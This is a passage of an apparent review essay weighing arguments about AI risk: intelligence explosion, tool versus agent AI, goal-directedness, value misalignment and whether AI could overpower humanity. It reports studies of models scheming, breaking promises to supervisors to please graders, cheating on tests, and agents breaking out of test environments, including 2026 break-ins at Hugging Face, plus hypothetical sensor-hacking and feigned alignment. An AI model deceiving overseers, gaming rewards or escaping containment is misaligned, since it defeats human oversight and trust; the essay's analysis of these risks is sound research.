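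Thorstad also expects AI progress to slow down, because ideas become harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones. A billion dollars of drug research, adjusted for inflation, yielded more than 40 drugs approved in the US in the 1950s, but fewer than one in the 2000s. Chip makers kept doubling the number of transistors on a chip every two years or so, but they needed enormous increases in labour and capital to do it, because the productivity of their research fell eighteenfold between 1971 and 2014. Thorstad argues that replacing human researchers with AI would not solve the problem, because the remaining discoveries are harder for any researcher to make, human or AI.

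Bottlenecks are another reason for doubt. If AI could do nine-tenths of a process instantly but the last tenth took as long as before, the whole process would be only ten times faster. Building chip factories and generating power might be such slow steps. Computing power has also had diminishing returns, with exponential increases producing roughly linear improvements in performance in chess, Go, weather prediction and protein folding.

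Thorstad therefore thinks that defenders of the hypothesis need strong evidence, and that they have not supplied it. The philosopher David Chalmers, for example, argued that more intelligent designers make proportionately more intelligent systems. He cited Alan Turing, who was only somewhat more able than an average person but designed a computer, while the average person would have designed nothing important. Thorstad replies that one case from the earliest days of computing, when the easy discoveries were still available, cannot show that growth would continue through many rounds of self-improvement.

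Diminishing returns do not settle the question, because self-improving AI also gains more AI researchers as it improves. Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson compared the two effects in Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). They imagined that AI already does all AI research and that the number of computers stays fixed, so progress can come only from better software. In the simplest case, doubling the software's efficiency lets the same computers run twice as many AI researchers.

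Their key quantity, r, is the number of times software doubles each time the total research effort doubles. (It is unrelated to the interest rate r.) Each doubling of software takes 2^(1/r) times as much research as the last, but twice as many AI researchers are available to do it. So each doubling takes 2^(1/r − 1) times as long as the one before. The doublings speed up if r is above 1 and slow down if it is below 1. The table shows an example of each, assuming that the first doubling takes a month.

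| | r = 0.7 | r = 3 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Research needed, compared with the previous doubling | 2.7 times | 1.26 times |
| Time needed, compared with the previous doubling | 1.35 times | 0.63 times |
| Length of the first five doublings, in days | 30, 41, 55, 74, 100 | 30, 19, 12, 7.6, 4.8 |
| Total for five doublings | 300 days | 73 days |

Ideas get harder to find in both columns, so Thorstad's examples from drugs and chips cannot by themselves rule out an explosion. With r at 3, infinitely many doublings would take only about 81 days, so r would have to fall at some point as software approached physical limits. But progress can be fast even when r is below 1. In the left-hand column, software improves about 30-fold in less than a year, starting from AI that can already replace AI researchers.

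Nobody knows the true value of r. Eth and Davidson relied largely on estimates from *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?*, by the research group Epoch AI. The central estimates were 1.4 for image recognition (range 0.8 to 2.4) and 0.8 for computer chess. Researchers' computing power for experiments was also growing in the years these estimates cover, which may have made their efforts look more productive than they were. To estimate r with hardware held fixed, Eth and Davidson lowered their best guess to between 0.5 and 2. *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* also attributes the experts' disagreement to flawed data and models.

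Davidson and Houlden (2025), in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, used a median of 1.2 and estimated about a 60% chance that progress would accelerate. They also estimated about a 60% chance that AI would make more than three years' worth of progress in one year, and about a 20% chance that it would make more than ten years' worth. They called their model a back-of-the-envelope calculation.

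The model differs most from Thorstad's in its treatment of bottlenecks. In it, extra thinking can always partly make up for a fixed supply of computers, although with diminishing returns. If some experiments have to be run and take as long as before, Thorstad's arithmetic applies and the speed-up has an upper limit. Eth and Davidson reply that AI researchers could choose better experiments and run smaller ones. They note that OpenAI predicted some of GPT-4's properties from models trained with less than a thousandth of the computing power.

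Both sides could be partly right. Three years of progress in one year would be far less than the explosion Thorstad argues against. But it took about three years to get from GPT-2, which could barely stay on topic, to ChatGPT. A similar advance within a year, starting from AI as good as expert researchers, would leave little time to find and fix failures.

### What recent progress has changed

Of the critics' claims, recent progress has most weakened the claim that AGI is far off. AI has advanced faster than even Cotra predicted in some of her forecasts. The theorems that AI had proved by August 2026 also make it hard to argue that systems trained on statistical patterns cannot do original intellectual work.

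Mathematics requires no robots or factories, however, and a computer can check a proof, so the results are much more relevant to the first steps in Allyn-Feuer and Sanders's table than to the later ones. Thorstad also remarked that there may be little room left to improve basic algorithms because people have worked on them for so long. But in 2025, Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve, a system that uses language models to write and refine programs, found a way to multiply two four-by-four matrices (grids) of complex numbers in 48 multiplications, one fewer than a well-known method from 1969 needs. Some room for improvement therefore remained, although a theoretical advance like this need not make AI cheaper to train.

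AI also does some AI research. In 2025, Eth and Davidson described companies using it to write code, analyse papers and generate training data. It could already outperform human experts at some AI research tasks with a two-hour limit, although people did better with more time. So far, this looks more like the gradual spread Garfinkel described than a "brain in a box".

None of this shows whether self-improvement will keep accelerating. Eth and Davidson's calculation starts from the point where AI does all of the research, and we can't infer from AI's success at part of the work how much progress each doubling of research effort would produce. Eth and Davidson also noted that AI struggled with longer and less well-defined tasks. As long as people have to do some of these tasks, they may be the slow tenth in Thorstad's example, and AI research can speed up a great deal without continuing to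 accelerate.

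## Will powerful AI pursue goals of its own?

Even if powerful AI arrives soon, it may not pursue goals of its own. A system that only answered questions could be far more intelligent than any person and still leave every decision to its users. Holden Karnofsky raised this possibility in 2012, when he was running GiveWell. Ten years later, Grace raised a related doubt about the first of her three steps, that superhuman AI will probably be goal-directed.

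### Karnofsky's tools and agents

Karnofsky (2012) wrote *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)* after people repeatedly asked GiveWell to evaluate the institute, now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). He objected that the institute simply assumed an AGI would have a utility function, a formula that scores every possible outcome, and would reshape the world to get the highest score. On that assumption, the institute wanted to work out a "Friendly" function, one compatible with what people want, before anyone built an AGI.

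Karnofsky's counterexample was Google Maps, which he called a tool. It scores possible routes by distance and likely traffic and displays the best one, but the driver decides whether to take it. A tool and an agent can both calculate which action would most increase some quantity, given the available data. The tool then displays that action, its likely consequences and the alternatives, while the agent carries the action out. If programmers can separate the calculation from what follows, they can leave out the instruction to act. Karnofsky saw no reason for a tool to deceive its users, although it could misinterpret a question and rank the wrong option first.

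He thought tools should be the "default picture" of AGI because practically all existing software could run this way. Even Watson, the IBM program that played the quiz show *Jeopardy!*, could just list its candidate answers with a score for each. He also suspected, with less confidence, that any intelligent system has to consider and score its options before it acts on one.

Tools also seemed safer to Karnofsky because people could inspect their reasoning and use them to test a proposed utility function before giving it to an agent. He put the chance of disaster at more than 90% if the institute switched on an all-powerful agent, even after 100 of the world's best-qualified people had checked the argument that it was Friendly, because complex plans usually fail when nobody can test them first. He concluded that the institute's work, if it affected the risk of extinction at all, would increase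 that risk.

Some people told Karnofsky that developers would build agents anyway, to gain power before their rivals did. He replied that anyone so reckless would ignore the institute's safety theory too, so the world would need security measures to stop them. His objections to the institute as a charity included its lack of impressive endorsements and achievements, its reluctance to test itself, and a theft in 2009 that cost it more than a fifth of that year's budget.

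### Why tools might turn into agents

Yudkowsky answered for the institute later that year in *Reply to Holden on ‘Tool AI’*, arguing that displaying a plan is harder than it sounds. Suppose an AI proposes a DNA sequence and predicts that the resulting protein will cure cancer. If scientists can't work out how the protein will fold, they have to trust the prediction. The AI's designers could require explanations that people understand, but then the AI has to model its users and choose its words for their effect on them. If it scored explanations by how well things turned out, it might lie to users because lying led to a better result by its own standards. Yudkowsky thought that designing a safe tool would therefore take much the same expertise as designing a safe agent.

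He also denied that most software works like Google Maps. Computers reallocate memory without a person's approval, and trading programs place orders within microseconds. People notice the programs that offer them suggestions because those are the ones they interact with.

The writer Gwern Branwen, in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, added economic reasons to let AIs act without human approval. If human approval takes up half the time needed for a stock trade, then even an infinitely fast AI can only double the speed of trading. As AI improves, the human also contributes less. In "advanced chess", where people play with the help of a program, grandmasters at first chose most of the moves. From around 2007, players increasingly won because their human opponent made a mistake, sometimes just by clicking on the wrong square. Customers also tend to want results more than advice. For example,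 a driver asks for directions because they want to reach their destination.

Gwern thought that agents would also be more intelligent, because they can choose which data to learn from, which experiments to run and when to use more computing power on a problem. An agent can also refrain from acting when that is best, so with enough training it should never do worse than a tool. *Tools want to become agents* adds that if someone asks a tool for the best plan to achieve a goal, the best plan may be to let the AI pursue the goal itself.

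Gwern conceded that regulation and fear of rare disasters might slow the shift to agents. His economic argument is about what people will build. It doesn't show that Karnofsky was wrong about safety, because tools could be safer than agents and still lose to them in the market.

Karnofsky changed his mind, but largely for other reasons. In *Some Key Ways in Which I've Changed My Mind*, which Open Philanthropy published in 2016, he explained that he had once taken the lack of expert support for the institute as a sign that experts had a strong counterargument. His best guess was that it concerned tools and agents. After he moved to San Francisco in 2013 and met more people who worked on machine learning, he came to think that many in the field had no concrete reasons to dismiss the risk, but were uninterested in it or afraid of looking unserious. He expected them to ignore or pan Bostrom's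 *Superintelligence*, but it won a lot of praise, the AI researcher Stuart Russell agreed that there was a problem, and Karnofsky saw nobody in the field use his tool argument against the book.

He also argued on technical grounds that reinforcement learning, which trains a system by rewarding successful behaviour, might make it easier to build an effective agent than an effective tool, and that modern AI systems were harder to inspect than he had hoped. He still thought tools had some potential. His account is good evidence that experts had no unpublished refutation of the institute's views. It is weaker evidence against his own argument, because researchers who had barely thought about the risk had little reason to make that argument.

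### Drexler's bounded services

In *Reframing Superintelligence*, a report for Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, Drexler (2019) developed the tool view into a broader picture of how AI might become superhuman. He imagined a growing collection of AI services, each of which does a limited task with limited time and resources. A translation service might encode more knowledge of psychology, history and chemistry than any human expert has, because this knowledge helps with translation. But its task ends once it has translated the text, and training it to translate well and efficiently does not reward planning for anything else.

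Together, these services could do everything people expect of an AGI, including developing new services. Even very fast progress in AI would not require an agent that rewrites itself, because some systems could search for better algorithms while others tested and monitored the products. Drexler said in a 2018 talk at EA Global, the movement's main conference, that "agents are not central, they are products."

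Drexler's view is harder to refute than Karnofsky's because it allows for agents. A self-driving car, for example, acts without asking its passengers, but its task is narrow, and its manufacturer can train and test new versions before installing them. Drexler would be proved wrong only if companies built agents with open-ended goals and found them more useful than a set of limited ones. He warned that his alternative, AI services, could still empower bad actors and make dangerous agents easier to build.

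### How goal-directed does dangerous AI have to be?

Grace points out that "goal-directed" can mean several things, and that the usual reasons to expect goal-directed AI may not be reasons to expect the dangerous kind, which is close to utility maximisation. A utility maximiser always chooses whatever does best according to one consistent ranking of all possible outcomes. It has a reason to control anything that affects those outcomes, so most goals it could have would bring it into conflict with everyone else. Suppose one person wants everything to be red and another wants everything to be a cube. Both could have their way in a world of red cubes, but if each project might fail for lack of energy, they will fight over it.

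No physical machine can be a perfect maximiser, because the calculations are too demanding. Grace uses the term "pseudo-agents" for machines that push towards a goal without being maximisers. They range from a thermostat to a system that would upgrade the house, pay for research and build a mining empire to keep one room at the right temperature. "Weak pseudo-agents" make an outcome much more likely while behaving even less like maximisers than people do. For example, they may never look for new ways to bring the outcome about or modify themselves to pursue it more consistently.

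Grace describes a robot that tidies a house by following a huge number of if-then rules, such as moving north if it is in the hallway, or raising its hands to its waist if it is in the kitchen with its hands by its legs. With enough well-chosen rules, the robot could keep the house tidy without ever comparing a tidy house with an untidy one. If someone locked a cupboard and no rule covered locked cupboards, the robot would not search for the key or try to stop people from locking things. It would also not tend to become more like a maximiser, unless one of its rules happened to cause that.

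Buyers might prefer AI systems that are only moderately goal-directed. Some goal-directedness is commercially useful, but if a system that maximises an objective causes disaster when that objective is slightly wrong, it will probably also cause smaller unwelcome surprises, which customers will notice. Employers often prefer staff who reliably follow the rules to staff who advance the company's interests in unforeseen ways. Grace therefore expects the market to favour moderate agency, though probably more than is good for society, since some of the harm falls on people other than the buyer.

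Grace also doubts that coherence arguments guarantee a drift towards maximisation. Imagine a system that prefers apples to bananas, likes bananas and oranges equally, prefers oranges to pears, and prefers pears to apples. It notices that it sometimes treats oranges as better than pears and sometimes as worse, so it lowers oranges to the level of pears. But it now prefers apples to bananas, bananas to pears, and pears to apples, so its preferences are still circular. She thinks failed repairs are probably rarer than successful ones, but she doesn't know how strong the pressure towards coherence is or how much coherence a disaster would require.

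Jenner and Treutlein (2022), in *Response to Katja Grace's AI x-risk counterarguments*, reply that the case for AI risk doesn't need utility maximisers. They call a system goal-directed if it fairly reliably achieves some objective, however it works internally, and they argue that the danger depends on how difficult the objective is. They agree that a weak pseudo-agent could safely drive a car. But a system that reliably does something all of humanity currently can't do, such as preventing all diseases, almost by definition has to find new and strange methods. They think most of those methods would involve things like acquiring resources or manipulating people.

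Jenner and Treutlein expect people to keep setting AI harder objectives, partly because of competition. For example, once one party uses AI to win elections, the other needs AI that can beat it. They accept that buyers will avoid systems known to be harmful, but argue that people might not notice the harm, or that safety methods might work up to some level of ability and then suddenly fail. They admit that they have only intuitions about which objectives are hard enough to be catastrophic.

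The reply also seems more convincing for objectives that other people stand in the way of, like winning an election, than for tasks that are merely difficult. The theorems that AI has proved required new approaches, but those approaches were only steps in a proof.

### How agentic is today's AI?

In April 2023, a few weeks after OpenAI released GPT-4, Ben West posted *Can we evaluate the "tool versus agent" AGI prediction?* on the movement's forum, asking whether Karnofsky or his critics had been right. One commenter thought both had been fairly wrong, because AI had become more general than the tool camp expected but was still "extremely non-agentic". Another thought AI was clearly heading towards agents, and promised to admit being very wrong if, five years later, the most advanced systems were still basically autocomplete and couldn't take long series of actions without people.

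Karnofsky's forecast that tools would be the default has failed, largely for the reason Gwern gave, and companies now sell AI agents. In *Aren't AIs just tools?*, an online supplement to their 2025 book, Yudkowsky and Nate Soares note that AI companies make their systems agentic because it makes business sense and users want it. Grace had also suggested that, if her doubts were right, customers might mostly want systems like the GPT-3 of 2022, which turn an input into an output without trying to achieve anything.

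Today's agents also find strange ways to complete their tasks. Yudkowsky and Soares describe how OpenAI's o1 model broke out of its test environment to fix broken tests, and the 2026 break-in at Hugging Face was far more serious. A robot made of household reflexes would not do this. But an agent can go to surprising lengths to complete one task without having a goal that it carries into the next.

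The evidence so far mostly supports Grace on that question. *A Taxonomy of Cognitive Capability Gaps in Generative and Agentic AI*, a review published in August 2026, concludes that most current systems respond to prompts without keeping stable goals between interactions. Over long tasks, agents get distracted, accumulate errors and drift away from their instructions.

Researchers disagree about whether language models have consistent preferences. In 2025, Mantas Mazeika and colleagues had models choose between pairs of statements and found that a utility function fitted the choices well, especially in larger models. *Institutional AI* (2026) cites this work as evidence that models develop coherent preferences as they get larger, and notes that larger models were also more opposed to having their values changed.

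Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026), in *Incoherent Values?*, set a harder test. They wrote seven versions of each of 100 statements, from least to most attractive, and had models compare every version with the same 30 other statements. A coherent model should never choose a statement less often when it becomes more attractive. GPT-5.4 met this standard in 41% of comparisons without reasoning and in 59% when it reasoned first. The smaller GPT-5.4 Mini did better, with 54% and 74%, so coherence did not simply increase with size. The failures are hard to reconcile with one consistent ranking of all outcomes. They don't mean that models choose at random, because the test is strict: a model fails if it chooses the fourth version 50% of the time and the fifth 48%.

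Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, asked whether models fail because they consistently pursue the wrong thing or because they behave erratically. They gave a model the same task many times and split its errors into two parts:

error = bias² + variance

Hägele and colleagues measured "error-incoherence", the share of a model's error that comes from variance (scattered mistakes) rather than bias (consistent mistakes, such as always choosing the same wrong answer). This share was higher when models reasoned longer or took more actions, even among different attempts at the same question. When the researchers repeatedly asked Claude Sonnet 4 a question about being disconnected, it answered differently almost every time. They concluded that future AI is more likely to cause something like industrial accidents than to pursue a bad goal consistently.

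That forecast goes well beyond the data, which come from models released in 2025, tested mostly on exams and coding tasks with known right answers. Error-incoherence is also only the share of a model's error that comes from variance, so it can rise while total error falls. If a model's squared bias is 0.1 and its variance 0.3, its error-incoherence is 75%. A better model with figures of 0.02 and 0.08 makes far fewer mistakes but has an error-incoherence of 80%. A capable system could therefore have a high score and still occasionally pursue the wrong thing quite consistently.

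Training may also be creating at least one consistent tendency that nobody intended. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark and colleagues (2026) tested whether models try to please whatever grades them. A model that adopts a coding style because it believes the grader likes it might be trying to please the user, assuming the user likes it too. So they trained models to believe that the grader wanted one thing and the users or developers another, and checked whose wishes the models followed. Later versions of OpenAI's o3, from a training run without safety training, sided more with the grader than earlier ones did. This is a preference about how to do each task, which is still far from a plan that spans many tasks.

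Agents are also getting better at keeping to a goal within a task. In *Inherited Goal Drift*, Menon and colleagues (2026) told agents to maximise profits for a fictional hedge fund and then pressured them to do something else. Recent models mostly kept to the goal, but when they took over from a weaker agent that had already drifted from it, they often drifted too. Menon and colleagues point out that this unreliability currently limits the danger from deceptive AI, because an agent that can't keep to a goal can't scheme for long. It also makes agents less useful, so companies have a strong commercial reason to fix it.

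## Would an AI's goals be harmful, and could it overpower humanity?

An AI that keeps to a goal is dangerous only if the goal is bad for people and the AI can achieve it despite their opposition. These are the second and third steps of the argument Grace examined in August 2022, and she found gaps in both. Jenner and Treutlein replied seven weeks later. They mostly answered her objections about values, but on power they defended a different argument from the one she had criticised.

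### How close to human values is close enough?

People disagree about what a good future would look like, and they would probably still disagree about some of it however long they thought. Grace therefore pictures human values as a region rather than a single point. If an AI's values fell inside this region, a future under its control should be no worse, on average, than one under another person's control. Even one person might settle on different values depending on how they thought them through, so a slightly misaligned AI could have exactly the values you would have reached by reflecting differently.

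A larger region around this one contains values that incentives can hold in check. Malicious people, for example, mostly avoid doing anything terrible because it isn't in their interest. Grace thinks incentives can probably hold a narrower range of values in check for very capable AI than for people, but that the range isn't empty.

Showing that nobody can align AI perfectly, then, isn't enough to predict disaster. Grace uses d for the distance between an AI's values and the human values its developers tried to teach it. Nobody knows how small d must be to avoid disaster. The limit may also depend on the direction of the error, since the slightest difference in one respect could be fatal even if a large difference in another would do little harm.

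She suspects that d could be very small. People, like AIs, learn many of their values from examples, so an AI's errors might be about as large as the differences between people, and developers could shrink them by adding data. She also cannot think of a value system close enough to ours to result from extensive training but bad enough to cause a catastrophe. She wonders whether an AI with a slightly different idea of justice, or one that cared a little too much about satisfaction compared with joy, would ruin the future.

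Yudkowsky argued that value is fragile because leaving out one component can wreck the whole. An AI that understood everything people want except their dislike of boredom might fill the future with one perfect moment, repeated forever. Grace replies that faces are fragile in the same sense, since a face without a nose looks wrong, but image generators don't leave out noses. Almost none of the computer-generated faces on the website she consulted had an odd shape. A person writing down human values from memory may leave out boredom, just as a child drawing a face from memory may leave out the nose, but software that learns from many examples makes smaller mistakes.

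Grace makes an exception for the possibility that training accidentally produces an AI that understands its situation and pretends to have the intended goals until it is free to pursue its own. Those goals could be almost anything, so d could be enormous. Her guess that d is small assumes that developers avoid producing such an AI.

### Small errors and rare errors

Jenner and Treutlein agree that some small errors are harmless. Let U(s) be the true value of an outcome s and U′(s) the value that the AI gives it, and suppose that the AI is never wrong by more than ε:

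|U(s) − U′(s)| ≤ ε for every outcome s

The AI chooses the outcome with the highest U′. At worst, it overrates that outcome by ε and underrates the truly best one by ε, so its choice is at most 2ε worse than the best outcome. If outcomes are worth between 0 and 100 points and the AI's ratings are never off by more than one point, people lose at most two points.

They worry about an AI that is right about ordinary situations but completely wrong about a few strange ones. Suppose it scores 999,999 out of a million outcomes correctly but gives the highest score, 200 points, to one that is worth nothing. Its average error is only 0.0002 points, but it will choose the worthless outcome because it picks whichever outcome scores highest.

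Their example is an AI that hacks every sensor so that people believe all is well. If developers train an AI by rewarding whatever looks good to people, they will reward this deception too. More data of the same kind won't help, because it doesn't distinguish a good situation from one that merely looks good. The AI might even know that people would hate what it was doing, but that would make no difference unless its developers had found a way to make it care about its best understanding of what people want.

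They also think the comparison with faces fails once AI has to do better than people. A generator only has to produce more faces like the ones in its data, but there are no examples of superhuman work to copy. Developers could instead train a program to score how face-like an image is and then search for the image with the highest score, but with the systems of 2022, that image was not a face.

This answers Grace because it describes a value system she could not imagine, one that is nearly right and still disastrous. But the argument applies best to an AI that searches hard for whatever scores highest. An AI that mostly does what a good human worker would do has less reason to find the strange cases, so the strength of the answer depends partly on how goal-directed AI turns out to be. Jenner and Treutlein also point out that Grace gives no argument against the possibility that an AI is pretending,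 although they don't argue that this is likely.

Grace also argues that only an AI that cares about the distant future has much reason to take over the world. For example, someone who mainly wants to win a timed chess game should not spend the game gathering resources to become a better player. People often plan years ahead but rarely a century, so customers may not want AI that looks much further ahead than they do.

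Jenner and Treutlein reply that some people do have goals that stretch over a hundred years, and that goals for the next few years are dangerous enough. They think an AI could take over in less than a year, so a takeover might be the natural way for it to achieve something by next summer. This reply depends on AI being powerful enough to take over that quickly. If a takeover would take decades, her point about short-term goals stands.

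### Do skills and good goals arrive together?

The classic arguments treat making an AI capable and giving it good goals as two separate jobs, so developers might finish the first long before the second. Garfinkel questioned this in his 80,000 Hours interview, *Ben Garfinkel on scrutinising classic AI risk arguments*, by Lempel, Wiblin and Harris (2020). He suggested that for many tasks, learning the skill and learning what people want may be the same process. For example, a cleaning robot rewarded only for removing dust might throw out the carpet. Its bad goal makes it a useless cleaner, so its maker can't sell it until it has learned what people mean by a clean house.

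The point holds as long as customers can see the damage. They will return a robot that throws out the carpet, but they may be happy with one that has learned to hide dirt where they never look. The pressure to learn what people want is therefore weakest for the errors that Jenner and Treutlein describe.

Many people who expect AI to become skilled without acquiring the goals its developers intended cite human evolution. Natural selection favoured people who passed on their genes, but it produced people who use contraception and eat ice cream. Human abilities also advanced greatly in a tiny fraction of evolutionary time. Some advocates expect a similar "sharp left turn" in AI, in which a system's abilities suddenly spread to many fields and the methods that kept it aligned stop working.

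Quintin Pope, an alignment researcher who put the chance of doom at around 5%, argued that evolution is no guide to this. *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn* (Pope, 2023) won a first prize in the Open Philanthropy contest that Allyn-Feuer and Sanders also entered. Evolution adjusts a species' genes slightly once per generation, while a brain learns all the time, and at two updates per second it makes about 1.2 billion in 20 years. In most species, nearly everything an animal has learned dies with it. Humans began to pass their knowledge on through culture, and Pope argues that even if only one ten-thousandth of it survived, culture would still advance about 100,000 times as fast as evolution.

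According to Pope, human abilities leapt ahead because culture removed this bottleneck, and AI training has no bottleneck of the same size to remove. Developers spend most of their computing power on training one large model directly, rather than starting billions of long learning processes and deleting each one after making a tiny change to the design. Some researchers tried a method that put 10 to 40 times as much computing power into an inner learning process as into the outer one, but others got about the same results with almost no inner process.

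Pope rejects the lesson about goals for a similar reason. On the usual account, evolution trained people to like nourishing food, and their behaviour changed once ice cream existed. Pope replies that evolution shaped only the brain's learning process and its rewards. A child who eats ice cream today finds it rewarding and learns to want more. In his terms, people in the past and people today are the products of different training runs, so comparing them can't show how one trained system will behave in a new situation. In an earlier post, *Evolution is a bad analogy for AGI*, he recommends human learning as a better guide to how values form.

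*Response to Quintin Pope's Evolution Provides No Evidence* calls it "quite a leap" to stop citing evolution for anything. That standard would rule out most historical comparisons, because few share their exact mechanism with AI. A commenter on Pope's essay noticed a second jump after people took up farming, when they already had modern brains and culture. Removing one bottleneck explains that jump less well.

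Pope thinks AI could still progress very quickly if it did AI research or gathered its own training data. He considers the second riskier, because a model that repeatedly shapes its own training could drift away from human values. But he expects most alignment methods to keep working after such advances. He listed eight alignment techniques and eleven recent improvements in AI capabilities, and predicted that none of the improvements would clash disastrously with any of the techniques, except those that depend on a model's internal structure. He had not tested this prediction, but he urged others to do so.

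If he is right, advocates lose one reason to expect an AI's goals to be bad. They can still base their case on how training affects AI, and researchers now have some direct evidence about that.

### What have models learned from training?

In 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research tested models for scheming, which means appearing aligned while pursuing another goal. They looked for covert actions, such as withholding or distorting information relevant to the task. They saw scheming-like behaviour in several leading models, including OpenAI's o3, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, according to Digital Watch's *Researchers for OpenAI and Apollo find scheming behaviour in frontier AI models*.

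The two organisations' 2026 study of o3, which found that later versions sided more with their grader, also tested whether the model kept a promise. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026), a shorter account of the study by Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, describes the test. The researchers first trained two copies of the model on invented articles and textbooks. One copy learned that the grader rewards finishing the task by any means while OpenAI's leadership wants honesty, and the other learned the reverse. They then gave each copy a coding task in which it had to promise a supervisor that it wouldn't use a certain tool, although it couldn't finish the task without it. The table shows how often each copy broke its promise, with figures from the full paper, *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*.

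| Version of o3 | Grader rewards finishing the task | Grader rewards honesty | Difference |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Early in training | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late version broke its promise about 87% of the time before it read any invented documents, so the documents did not teach it to be dishonest. It became honest when it started to believe the grader wanted honesty.

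An observer who saw only the 9% might conclude that d was small. Højmark and colleagues point out that a model that cares about its grader can behave identically to one that shares its developers' aims, as long as the grader rewards what developers want. Training then has nothing to penalise. This is close to the problem Jenner and Treutlein raised in 2022, that rewards go to whatever looks good.

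The study also bears on Pope's optimism. He expects that training will mainly make a model repeat similar actions in similar circumstances. But when Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, trained the open model gpt-oss-120b to cheat on tests, the model also became much more likely to follow its grader's preferences on harmless choices of coding style. The gap in style between copies with opposite beliefs about those preferences rose from 33 to 86 percentage points. A second model, Kimi K2.5, changed far less after similar training.

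These findings show that developers can reward one thing and get a model that pursues another, a mismatch Grace thought might prove rare. They don't show that any released model aims to harm people. The versions of o3 came from a run without safety training, and seeking high marks is very different from seeking to rule the world. Whether such a mismatch could ever lead to catastrophe depends on what the model could do.

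### Would superior intelligence be enough?

Introductions to AI risk often say that humans dominate other animals because they are more intelligent, so a more intelligent AI would dominate humans. Grace thinks this mistakes the source of human power. She writes that human-level intelligence by itself gets you "a piece of rope after millions of lifetimes." She imagines Alice, a genius in the Stone Age, and Bob, an average person in modern America. Alice may struggle all day to get a pot of water, while Bob can order drinks from across the ocean. Grace attributes Bob's power to other people, who built up knowledge over many generations and now cooperate with him through banks and the internet.

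An AI somewhat more intelligent than any person should therefore not be able to outdo a whole society. The Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, took a hundred thousand people several years, and the brilliant mathematician John von Neumann's joining didn't remove the need for their labour. Grace notes that some tasks are different, because if no person can solve a mathematical problem, then society can't solve it either, and the first AI to do so surpasses everyone at once. The theorems AI has recently proved are successes of this kind, but they don't show that AI could beat a hundred thousand people at a project that needs their labour.

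She concedes that AI can probably coordinate and absorb humanity's written knowledge better than people can. But power also depends on a person's place in society, such as whether others employ, pay or listen to them, and people may refuse AI such a place. An AI doesn't need wages to work, so its owners will probably keep what it earns, and an AI that owns nothing would struggle to take over gradually.

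Grace also says that AI has to beat people who have AI tools of their own. In late 2022, an AI agent that made art would have been much faster than an artist of 2015 but hardly faster than an artist with an image generator. An agent would keep some advantages, just as someone who is good at mental arithmetic will do calculations more often than someone who has to find a calculator. That helps with buying cheap groceries, but anyone can take the time to find a calculator for a large financial decision. Grace expects people to take the time to use AI tools for important work such as advanced science. Employers also can't verify an AI's values, which is a reason to give sensitive jobs to people with tools.

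Gwern's history of advanced chess counts against this, because human partners eventually became a source of mistakes. But Grace argues that a smaller gap would make any loss of control slower and easier to counter with measures such as subsidising human involvement. She doesn't claim that people with tools would always keep up.

Being cleverer may also bring less power than people assume. People can already play noughts and crosses perfectly, and even a superb AI probably couldn't forecast the weather much further ahead than they can. Elephants are cleverer than gnats but don't rule them. Among people, someone with an IQ of 130 earns very roughly $6,000 to $18,500 a year more than an average person, which is a useful but limited advantage. Grace adds that it matters how much thinking AI does in total. A group of systems that together were slightly more capable than von Neumann probably couldn't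 take over the world, but the equivalent of a million human civilisations probably could.

Jenner and Treutlein don't answer these points one by one. Grace had defined superhuman AI as somewhat more capable than the most capable human, and they argue that it hardly matters if the first such systems can't overpower humanity, because people will keep building more capable AI until some of it can. They also argue that it doesn't matter if many tasks leave little room for improvement, as long as there is room to get better at taking over. They add that humanity will be safe only once nobody can build an AI able to overpower it, and they think that permanently preventing people from building one is harder than taking over the world.

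This reply makes a different argument from the one she criticised. It drops the claim that superhuman AI would be decisive soon after it arrived, and predicts a catastrophe "eventually" if AI develops without big advances in alignment. Applied to this argument, her objections are mostly about how much time people will have. The longer AI remains too weak to win, the more chance people have to make those advances, so a reply that sets timing aside can't show how large the risk is.

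A commenter on their reply raised the related objection that an AI that could have conquered the world of 2022 might later face a much better defended world, with other AI systems on the human side. Modern weapons have made soldiers far more powerful than their ancestors, but no soldier can take over even a small city alone, and coups often fail because the plotters can't trust one another. Similarly, AI systems might find it in their interest to work within a society that humans own, unless they could secretly cooperate.

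One of the two agreed that their reply hadn't dealt with this well. He still expected AI to improve much faster than people's ability to manage it. He also thought people could lose control without a coup, if they owned the whole economy on paper but found it harder and harder to get the results they wanted. The commenter answered that people already live with entities cleverer than themselves, such as large companies, and are better off than in the Stone Age.

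### Does the argument also condemn corporations?

Grace ends with the same comparison, replacing "AI system" with "corporation" in the three steps of the argument. Corporations pursue goals, and nobody knows how to give one exactly the goals that would be good for humanity. Their abilities also far exceed any individual's. By the same reasoning, we would expect them to destroy the world or gradually take it over. They do cause serious problems, but people broadly keep them under control, and many are glad they exist.

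One could object that corporations consist of people, who can restrain them, or that corporations aren't intelligent or coherent enough to be a threat. But as Grace says, anyone making the argument about AI then needs to mention these points and show that AI is different.

Jenner and Treutlein offer such a difference. A corporation has no clear way to become more powerful than humanity, because it employs only a small part of humanity and its staff only partly share its aims, which makes them hard to coordinate. Jenner and Treutlein think AI's abilities can grow much further. This is a good answer, but it adds a premise that was missing from the three steps. The case for AI risk now also depends on how far AI's abilities can grow and how well many AI systems can work together, not just on whether they are intelligent and have goals.

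The two sides disagree less than their titles suggest. Grace concludes that existential risk from AI is "a reasonable concern" but sees no reason to think it overwhelmingly likely. Jenner and Treutlein don't estimate how likely it is or discuss how hard alignment will be.

### Failures that people caught

The break-in at Hugging Face was one of several in 2026 by AI agents that companies were testing. The developers had not intended the break-ins. As far as investigators could tell, the agents were mostly trying to complete the tests or find out how they worked, and were not trying to seize power.

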